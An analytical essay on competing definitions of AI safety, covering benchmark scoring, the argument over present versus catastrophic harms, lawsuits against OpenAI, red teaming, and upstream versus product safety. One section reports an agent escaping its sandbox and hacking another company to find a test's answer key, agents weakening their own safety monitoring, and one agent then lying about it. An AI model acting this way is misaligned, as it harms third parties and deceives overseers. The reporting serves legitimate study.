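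Even on weapons, the benchmark and a frontier lab's tests measure different things. MLCommons uses requests that a malicious or vulnerable person might make, including some simple attempts to get round the model's defences, and counts the unacceptable answers. OpenAI's biological weapons tests use a version of the model that almost never refuses. A model can therefore do well on the benchmark and still reach OpenAI's High threshold. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert attacker would get substantially more unsafe answers than their benchmark does.

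The MLCommons scoring has the same weakness as Google's scale for LaMDA, because it counts every violation equally. MLCommons uses 1,000 prompts for each category, and the overall score is the percentage of the 12,000 answers that break the rules. An answer about money, medicine, law or voting breaks them if it gives advice without a disclaimer, even if the advice is correct. An accurate answer about how to vote, with no disclaimer or link to an official source, can therefore worsen the score as much as an explanation of how to make nerve gas.

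In this example, with invented numbers, two very different chatbots get the same overall score:

| Unacceptable answers | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons (of 1,000) | 0 | 100 |
| Specialised advice (of 1,000) | 100 | 0 |
| All other categories (of 10,000) | 20 | 20 |
| Overall (of 12,000) | 120 (1.0%) | 120 (1.0%) |

MLCommons also grades each category separately, and those grades would show that B is far more dangerous. But it designed the overall grade for people without technical knowledge who are deciding whether to buy or release a system, and they are probably the least likely to read the category grades. A single grade can hide the kind of trade-off that a shared list revealed with toxicity filters. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a later version could score each answer on a scale instead of pass or fail.

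### The argument over the word

Some people would rather use separate names for these problems. In the Semafor article *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as wanting different names for "having AIs not kill everyone" and for getting banks' AI systems to make fair loans. Yudkowsky argues that these are different risks and that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. The methods do differ a good deal. A lender can check its model against thousands of old loans, but researchers studying human extinction have no past cases to use.

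Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, gave Semafor a more modest version of this advice, saying that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes. Politics was another reason for separate names. Google's Gemini had recently produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black, and someone at a meeting of a White House advisory committee feared that conservatives would come to see all AI safety work, including work on biological weapons, as "woke AI".

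Albergotti compares AI safety to workplace safety. The US agency that protects workers from physical harm isn't responsible for discrimination or retraining, and Albergotti thinks it would do its job worse if it were. The comparison is good, but workplace discrimination has its own agency and laws, so splitting "AI safety" in two inside a company helps only if someone there is responsible for the problems that "safety" no longer covers.

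Yudkowsky also guessed that people who work on AI bias were broadening the term to stop efforts to prevent extinction. He offered no evidence for this, and another account suggests otherwise. According to *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a blog post by a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. They hoped to make their concern more respectable by grouping it with problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing.

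This worked well enough that some of them wanted a narrower term again, and they popularised "AI existential safety" to mean work to reduce the risk of extinction. Yarin Gal, the institute's other research director, called his own work AI safety, without the word "existential".

Other names also had problems. "Long-term safety" implied the danger was far off. "AI alignment" began as a name for keeping a superintelligent system from going rogue, but by 2022 Google was using "AI value alignment" for work that taught a chatbot not to give investment tips. "AI safety" has since become shorthand for existential safety again, although many people still use it more broadly. Some groups have switched to "AI security", including the UK institute, which changed its name in 2025. Much of this history is one participant's recollection, so it is weak evidence about other people's motives. Still, it gives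 little reason to expect a new name to keep its narrow meaning for long.

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Semafor that AI safety had always had a broad definition and that the UK tried to narrow it in 2023. Her account doesn't fit the early documents well either. Microsoft's 2018 principles listed fairness separately from safety, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* left fairness mostly to other researchers. But that paper also avoided superintelligence, so neither side has a strong claim to the original meaning.

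Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls safety a "boundary object", a term that lets groups work together without agreeing on exactly what it means. Such a term is less useful for writing a law. The *Blueprint* treated discrimination as a safety problem, while SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, focused on mass casualties and very large financial losses. Wang points out that a model that met one standard might not meet the other.

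### What a narrow definition excludes

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, make the opposite complaint to Yudkowsky's, arguing that the dominant definition of AI safety is already too narrow. It covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, while racism and other discrimination come under ethics or fairness and get less weight. They take their theory from the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as though he stood for all human beings. They conclude that whether a harm counts as a "catastrophe" or as mere "bias" depends on who suffers it rather than how severe it is.

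They also argue, more practically, that frontier safety frameworks influence research. A framework sets out which test results require a company to act. That influences which tests researchers build, and the tests influence which research gets funded and published. Apart from a couple, such as NVIDIA's and Cohere's, the frameworks have no threshold that requires a developer to act when a model works much worse for Black users. Silva and Oduro also found that safety papers at major conferences hardly ever mention race.

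The claim about severity is only partly convincing. One of their examples is a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. If widely used, such an algorithm might seriously injure thousands of people, enough to meet the scale in OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm. OpenAI would probably still not track it as a catastrophic risk, because the harm would build up gradually and developers could correct the algorithm. Speed and reversibility therefore explain part of the distinction between catastrophe and bias, regardless of who is harmed.

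But the practical argument is strong, because the label can affect what a company has to do. Microsoft's promise to pause development, for example, applies to frontier risks and not to fairness gaps. Companies could also write the missing fairness threshold. For narrow products such as lending models, a limit on the gap between groups is easier to define and test than most thresholds for weapons, although setting one for a general assistant would be much harder.

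Companies can take advantage of either vocabulary. If "safety" covers everything, a company can publish a low toxicity score and call its model safe without testing for anything worse. A company can also use separate names for the two problems to justify working on the easier one and leaving the other to somebody else. OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework defined severe harm more exactly, which made the policy clearer but also gave OpenAI a reason to remove persuasion from the risks that could hold back a model's release.

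On balance, separate names are better for reporting results, though they don't require separate teams. Readers who see one score for hate speech and another for biological weapons won't mistake the first for the second.

### Microsoft's red team

At Microsoft, a single red team tests products for different kinds of harm. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Microsoft set up the team in 2018 to look mainly for security flaws, such as ways to steal data or fool a classifier. The team later worked increasingly on what it calls safety impacts or responsible AI harms, including hate speech, self-harm and child abuse content. Labels vary even within Microsoft, since the company's Responsible AI Standard puts demeaning output under fairness.

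The distinction between security and responsible AI differs from the one between product harm and catastrophic risk. The team considers whether large models contain enough information about weapons or hacking to be dangerous, but most of its examples concern ordinary products. Its experience still shows how one group can handle problems that need different kinds of evidence.

The team describes each problem in the same format, which includes the system, the user, the weakness and the impact. The user doesn't have to be an attacker. In one exercise, testers played users in distress. In another, they asked an image generator for pictures of people such as secretaries and bosses without specifying gender, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker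 extracts it on purpose.

Some harms are harder to measure than others, even in a common format. Testers can usually reproduce a security flaw, explain it and judge how serious it is. When a chatbot produces something offensive, they may not know what caused it or how likely it is to happen again, and they need a detailed policy to decide whether it counts as harmful. A language model can reliably spot hate speech, but the team relies on human specialists to judge answers about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons.

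Bullwinkel and colleagues don't compare their results with those of separate teams, so there is no evidence that the combined team finds more problems. The arrangement is at least workable for a company that can afford both kinds of expertise. The work is still divided, since product teams develop the fixes and other groups run the standard safety benchmarks. The red team had made least progress on the part of the catastrophic-risk view that the shared lists leave out, and it still listed how to test models for deception and self-replication as an open question.

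## Whether present harms or possible catastrophes should come first

A company that reports its results on hate speech and biological weapons separately still has to decide how much money and staff time to give each. People may disagree about this because they differ on what counts as evidence of a risk, how to weigh a harm's severity against its probability, or whether attention to one harm leaves less for the others. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely and someone who thinks nobody can estimate its likelihood may both put present harms first, but different evidence would change their minds.

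### Injuries and warnings

Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, want evidence of harms that people have already suffered. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, housing discrimination, and wage theft through software that manages workers. They think policy should draw on independent, peer-reviewed research, and they call many of the AI industry's publications "junk science" because outsiders can't reproduce the results. That criticism is fair for GPT-4, because OpenAI didn't disclose the training data, so nobody outside the company could check its claim that the model solved problems it hadn't seen before.

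This standard suits harms that leave victims and records, but it can't give advance warning of something unprecedented. The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals in its booster rockets warned that the seals could fail in cold weather. They had no large statistical trials to support their warning, and managers overruled them. The shuttle exploded the next day, killing its crew of seven. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers at the agency put the risk at about 1 in 100.

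Expert judgment, then, may be the best evidence available for a new danger, but it is weaker evidence for AI than it was for the shuttle. The engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas researchers who warn of human extinction are predicting the behaviour of systems that nobody has built yet. Price acknowledges both this difference and the disagreement among leading AI scientists.

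Some safety researchers make the opposite complaint, that the critics' proposals are too vague to act on. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. An engineer told to make a model "more just" may not know what to change.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a company can afford only one of two safety programmes, which cost the same. The numbers here are invented. Each year, bad medical advice from the company's chatbot makes 50,000 users ill for one day each. The first programme would halve this harm, preventing 25,000 days of illness a year. The second would cut by a tenth the probability that criminals use the company's model in a cyberattack that kills 100,000 people. If each victim loses 10,000 days of life (about 27 years), the attack would take a billion days of life in total.

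| Probability of the attack each year | Days saved by better medical advice | Expected days saved by preventing attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 25,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 4,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 25,000 | 1,000,000 |

The ranking of the two programmes reverses when the probability of an unprecedented attack crosses 1 in 4,000. Nobody can estimate that probability well enough to tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000, so two careful people could use the same method and rank the programmes in opposite orders.

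Spending on the bigger risk also isn't always the better use of money. If the probability of an attack is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 100,000 days a year, twice the loss from bad advice. The first programme still saves more days because it removes a larger share of the harm from bad advice than the second removes from attacks. If the second programme cut the probability of an attack by only 1%, that probability would have to be above 1 in 400 for the second programme to save more than the first.

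In a 2023 interview that Silva and Oduro quote, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that once people are extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". This is true, but it leaves out how likely extinction is and how much a company's work would reduce that chance, and a company needs to know both.

Price argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a crude upper limit, Price suggests that the risk AI poses to the whole species should not exceed the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about 1 in 10 million. People who dismiss the danger therefore have the burden of proof, and Price criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing it in a 2023 editorial without meeting that burden.

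One objection is that anyone could then stop any project by alleging a big enough disaster, however far-fetched. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, mention a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%, if AI reaches human-level intelligence. The survey only measures opinions, and the researchers could all be wrong in the same direction, but it is enough to make the danger worth studying. It isn't enough to set a budget, because a risk can be far too large to ignore and still come second, as the attack does at 1 in 10,000.

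### The distraction argument

According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction takes money, talent and political attention from people AI is already harming. In 2023 hundreds of industry leaders and academics signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Hanna and Bender call the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House that summer "toothless", and they think corporate labs use reports about imaginary scenarios to misdirect regulators. Bender was still making this case in May 2026, telling the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

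Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the argument step by step. It starts from four effects that talk of existential risk supposedly has:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate policy discussions and argue that they should regulate themselves.
- Companies steer public debate towards the future.
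- Politicians write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

The argument then needs a second premise, that these effects take something away from work on present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment. Executives have also dominated policy debates in other industries, including tobacco and energy, where they played down the risks of their products. Politicians also kept addressing present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes the same year he vetoed SB 1047.

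Some executives have also argued that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of more futuristic predictions. So positions other than warning of extinction can also suit a technology company.

The best reply to the distraction argument is that both kinds of harm often need the same remedies. A regulator that can inspect a company's models and punish it for hiding test results can use those powers against both biased lending and AI help with weapons. In their 2023 *TIME* article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argue that dealing with AI's present problems could help prevent extinction. Price likewise thinks that regulators who ignore either kind of risk are handicapping themselves.

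This reply doesn't remove every trade-off, and Swoboda and colleagues concede as much. Cleaning biased and toxic text out of training data, for example, may do nothing about existential risk. The UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit did emphasise existential risk, which they think is natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits concentrate on global warming more than on habitat loss. (One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the institute that Tegmark co-founded.)

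Most of their evidence also concerns politicians and public debate. The distraction argument is more plausible inside a company, where an engineer testing whether a model will help with nerve agents has less time to work on speech recognition. Evidence of whether companies actually moved people from one kind of work to the other would have to come from their hiring and team cuts.

### Does reading about extinction change what people worry about?

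Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the distraction argument in three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and no one took part twice.

Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes (its "capability"), how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. Only the third study used all three ratings.

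The table shows how reading the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so they adjusted the p-values. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
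| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The best evidence for distraction is the second study's 0.42-point fall, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The fall didn't recur in the third study, which was larger and asked each person to rate every statement instead of one. The third study's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly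 −0.2 to +0.4 points for that rating, so the headlines may have reduced concern slightly but probably not by much.

Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, and they rated the impact of the two about equally. Anyone doing the calculation above would rate extinction as far worse than biased software, so most participants probably weren't doing it. However, the rating scale stopped at 10, which left little room to show the difference.

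These experiments measure public concern just after people have read a few headlines. A person can worry about both a biased algorithm and a pandemic without one worry reducing the other, but companies have limited budgets, which executives set with customers, investors, rivals and the law in mind. The research overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

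The result does make one kind of distraction less likely, in which stories about extinction make voters stop caring about present harms and companies feel less pressure to fix them. Advocates of AI regulation may even struggle to keep the public concerned about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about it have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

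### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Nine US states sued OpenAI in 2026. The Florida Attorney General (2026) filed the first suit on 1 June, against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In its announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the office accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to children while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings.

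Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October under their consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

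The states still have to prove all this. OpenAI points to its protections for children and says that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity. It also says that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. But that average could hide a small number of distressed teenagers who talk to it for hours, and they are the users most at risk.

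If the states are right, "minor" is a poor description of product harms. A 16-year-old who dies 60 years early loses nearly 22,000 days, almost as many as the first programme in the invented example saves in a year. The harm also looks less like offensive language than like Dinan and colleagues' yea-sayer and impostor effects, in which a chatbot agrees with something harmful or stands in for an expert. Those researchers were thinking about ordinary chatbots, but the defendant is now a frontier lab.

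The same suits also include the dangers that frontier labs fear. The October complaints accuse OpenAI of creating rogue models that hacked into other companies and lied to users, and Idaho alleges a "plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Six of the eight states had already signed an August letter to Altman about a hacking incident.

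This counts against the simplest form of the distraction argument, since fear of rogue models evidently didn't stop these prosecutors from pursuing harms to children. But it doesn't show that one concern strengthened the other. Florida had sued before the hacking incident. In August, Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' use of social media, which gave states a good reason to try similar claims against a chatbot.

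### Escaped agents and simulated attacks

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of an AI agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. It ran the test without the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity, in an environment that should have had no internet access. According to public reports summarised in an August letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts, the agent got online through a software flaw and spent days breaking into Hugging Face's systems. It took more than 17,000 "attacker actions" in search of the answer key to the test. OpenAI didn't realise its agent was responsible until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

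This is reward hacking, as with Amodei and colleagues' imaginary cleaning robot, but here the system harmed another company. Hanna and Bender had dismissed "all-powerful machines possibly going rogue" as a fantasy and compared language models to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions. The agent was far from all-powerful, but unlike a Magic 8 Ball, it pursued an aim that its developers hadn't intended, against people who had nothing to do with the test.

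OpenAI said in October that its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July incident. By then it had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two further cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

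The UK AI Security Institute's December results concern misuse more than misalignment. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), the institute reports that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the July intrusion, had never succeeded. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the labs' early warnings about hacking now look much better founded than they did in 2023, when GPT-4 was poor at it.

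The results still don't give the probability of a catastrophe. The attack in the invented example requires that a model is capable of it, that someone gets hold of that model without its safeguards and uses it, and that the victims' defences fail. The overall probability is roughly the product of their probabilities. Suppose a company had put the first at 10% and now puts it at 100%. If the other two stay the same, its estimate rises tenfold, for example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the two programmes change places. If defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws first, the third probability could fall and cancel out much of the increase.

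Neither the incidents nor the cyber tests show that a model can cause human extinction or help a novice make a biological weapon. The states allege that conversations with ChatGPT led to deaths, so the worst harm to individuals so far is still a matter of product safety.

### What would settle the rest

The most useful missing figure on harms to users is how often they occur. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people ChatGPT has harmed or helped in a crisis, and some of those it harmed might have come to harm anyway. OpenAI could give a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its users first and compare how often dangerous conversations occur in each half. The lawsuits may also make internal records public.

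For cyberattacks, researchers could repeat the institute's tests with active defenders and normal safeguards. They also need to know how often agents misbehave per million tasks, because 19 published cases could mean that misbehavior is increasing or just that a company has started looking for it. An outside auditor with access to the logs could determine which explanation is right.

Testing the distraction argument would require staff and spending figures from several companies, broken down by type of harm, for the years before and after each company adopted a frontier safety framework. If spending on present harms fell only at companies that adopted a framework, the argument would be much stronger. If it fell at all the companies, or if both kinds of safety work lost money to product development, the critics would be wrong to blame work on catastrophic risks.

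No comparable data could establish the probability of extinction in advance. Evidence about smaller failures can change the estimate, but companies will have to set priorities while experts still disagree about the probability.

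## Whether safety belongs to the model or the product, and whether methods carry over

A company that has decided how much to spend on preventing each kind of harm must also decide whether to change the model, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests, or to work on the product around it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call these upstream and downstream safety. Traditional safety engineers work downstream, asking, for example, whether a self-driving car is safe on certain roads, at certain speeds and in certain weather. People who study frontier models tend to ask upstream questions, such as whether a model can explain how to make a bomb, regardless of who uses the model.

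### Laptops, aeroplanes and emails

Andrew Ng (2025), who co-founded Google Brain, argues in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* that applications can be unsafe but the underlying technology can't. He compares AI to a laptop, which people can use well or badly but which isn't dangerous in itself, and contrasts it with an unsafe aeroplane, which is likely to have a mishap even with a skilled and attentive pilot. He wants to stop harmful applications, such as deepfake pornography and unsafe medical diagnoses, and prefers the term "responsible AI" to "AI safety".

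A later incident weakens the comparison in one respect. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 although nobody was misusing it, so the incident was closer to a mishap with a skilled pilot than to the misuse of a laptop. The setting still mattered, because OpenAI had turned off the agent's usual filters.

*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for their newsletter AI Snake Oil, makes a more careful argument, mostly about misuse. Its main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that persuades someone to open a harmful link. The email itself may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline, with the harmful content on the linked web page, which the model has no access to. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

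They think the same is true of biological weapons, because most questions a would-be attacker needs to ask are about ordinary bioengineering. Even a model that never wrote anything false could help with disinformation. They cite research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. AI-generated images of child abuse are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. They originally said the same of intimate images made without the subject's consent, then corrected themselves, because a model can't detect whether the subject consented. A developer can still reasonably block all nudity, since the loss to other users is small. By that reasoning, whether to put a safeguard in the model depends largely on how much harmless use the safeguard would block.

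The frontier labs give two reasons for working on the model. First, some abilities are dangerous wherever the model is used, which is why OpenAI tests what an attacker could get out of a model before considering who its customers will be. Second, anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the developer's filters, and the developer can't recall the copy. By contrast, Microsoft could shut down its chatbot Tay quickly because it ran on Microsoft's computers. Korzekwa (2023, *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*) likewise objected that many proposed rules for advanced AI ignored the technical difficulty of building it safely.

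O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safeguards work best in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket rules don't help anyone choose between them. This seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't disagree as much as their title suggests. They still saw a use for red teaming, which was to give early warning of what attackers could soon do, such as automating a whole cyberattack, so that defenders could prepare. They also wanted outsiders to lead it. A developer has a reason not to look for hacking ability in its model, because if it finds some that it can't prevent, it has to admit that it is releasing the model anyway.

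In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that openly released models added little cybersecurity risk compared with what attackers already had. The early warning they wrote about has since come from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of OpenAI's Astra models. Someone would need to repeat the 2024 assessment for the models of 2026.

### A shop's assistant

Suppose a kitchen equipment shop rents a language model through a cloud service to answer customers' questions. The developer trained the model, and the cloud service runs it and sells filters for it. The shop writes the assistant's instructions, supplies product information and decides what the assistant may promise. The table shows four ways the assistant could fail.

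| Failure | Where to catch it | Who should answer for it | Test under the product-harm view | Test under the catastrophic-risk view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It insults a customer | A filter on its replies | The shop, which chose the filter's settings | Hostile messages, with a toxicity score for each reply | None, unless insults point to a wider fault in training |
| It gives worse answers to people who write in one dialect | The shop's comparison of answers, then the developer's training data | The shop and the developer | The same questions in two dialects | None in most frontier safety frameworks |
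| It invents a refund policy | A check against the shop's own documents | The shop | Questions whose answers the shop already knows | None, unless the model deceives on purpose |
| It helps someone make a pathogen | The developer's training and filters, and the cloud service's monitoring of accounts | Mainly the developer, though the law is unsettled | Off-topic requests that the assistant should decline | Expert questions to a version that almost never refuses |

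The insult is the easiest to catch because a filter can usually recognise it from the conversation alone. Kearns thinks controlling a generative model's output is generally easier than cleaning up its training data or its users' prompts.

A filter can't catch the dialect problem, because each poorer answer may be polite and plausible. The shop can find the gap only by comparing many answers across dialects. Suppose the assistant is right 95% of the time for customers who write in standard English and 88% for those who write in African American English. A test with 100 messages in each dialect has a margin of error of about 8 points, which is larger than the 7-point gap. With 400 messages in each, the margin falls to about 4 points. The shop can't retrain a rented model, so to address the problem it has to rewrite its instructions to the model, complain to the provider or switch models.

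Switching models may not help much. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports tests of six models that continued passages in standard English or African American English. All six assigned higher probability to standard English continuations, even when the passage so far was in African American English. The results were less uniform when the models had to choose between two continuations. Phi-4 chose standard English 59.9% of the time after African American English, while Gemma-3 chose African American English 63.4% of the time.

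Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for the refund, because the developer has never seen the shop's refund policy and can't test whether the assistant states it correctly. Kearns pointed out in 2023 that language models had no switch to turn creativity off when a user wanted facts. One of his remedies for invented citations was to connect the model to a database of real ones, and the shop can do the same with its policies.

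Requests for help with a pathogen differ from insults because an attacker can choose which product to use. Say 5,000 businesses rent the same model, and 99% of them block everything except questions about their own products. If the model's insults were spread evenly across the businesses, this blocking would prevent about 99% of them. Someone who wants help with a pathogen needs only one of the other 50 businesses. The shop should still block such questions, but that protects the shop far more than the public, whereas a safeguard in the model covers all 5,000 businesses.

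It doesn't cover them perfectly, for the reason Narayanan and Kapoor give. A patient attacker can ask a series of questions that each look like ordinary biology. The cloud service may do better by monitoring accounts, since someone who reads hundreds of messages from the same customer has much more information than a model answering one.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A failure like the invented refund policy reached a tribunal in Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims made after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied within a week and spent months trying to get some of the money back. An Air Canada representative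 admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline didn't pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the company was responsible for all the information on its website, including the chatbot's, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees.

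The company that offered the product was therefore liable, and the tribunal didn't discuss the chatbot's developer. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. Moffatt used it a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, so it may not have run on a large language model, but the reasoning would be the same if it had.

The case is a weak precedent. As Business Law Today notes, it isn't a court decision, and the tribunal was handling a small claim. The tribunal found negligence, so a company that had carefully tested its chatbot against its own policies might have had a better defence. The reasoning is also hard to extend to the pathogen example. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer, but most victims of a pandemic would never have dealt with the shop. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a month after the ruling that nobody had a good account of how to divide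 liability for misuse.

### How human feedback became product work

The two groups might share methods even if they work on different layers. Training from human feedback is the best-known example. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code but easy to recognise. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better attempt. This interested people worried about misalignment because it gave a system an objective that nobody could write down. OpenAI later used the method to turn GPT-3, which only continued a text, into GPT-3.5 and then ChatGPT, which were better at following requests.

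The purpose of training on human comparisons changed with what people compared. People comparing two summaries or two pieces of code usually choose the more accurate and better written one, so the reward model learns to favour accuracy and good writing, which customers also want. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) describe the complaint that alignment has become "business alignment", meaning fitting models to people's preferences about tasks such as copy-editing. They consider such verbal arguments, on either side, unreliable until someone has measured the effect.

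To measure it, they used the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of ability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's results into one capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the single dimension along which the models differ most. That dimension accounted for 70.8% of the variation. They then compared how the models ranked on capability and on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed, with the most capable model ranked least safe.

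| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
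| GCG | Resists computer-generated attacks on its safeguards | −28.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Doesn't fall back on stereotypes when facts are missing | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The ordinary ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four benchmarks in the table are hard to distinguish from tests of ability. A company could improve its scores on them just by training a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing and found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were susceptible to it.

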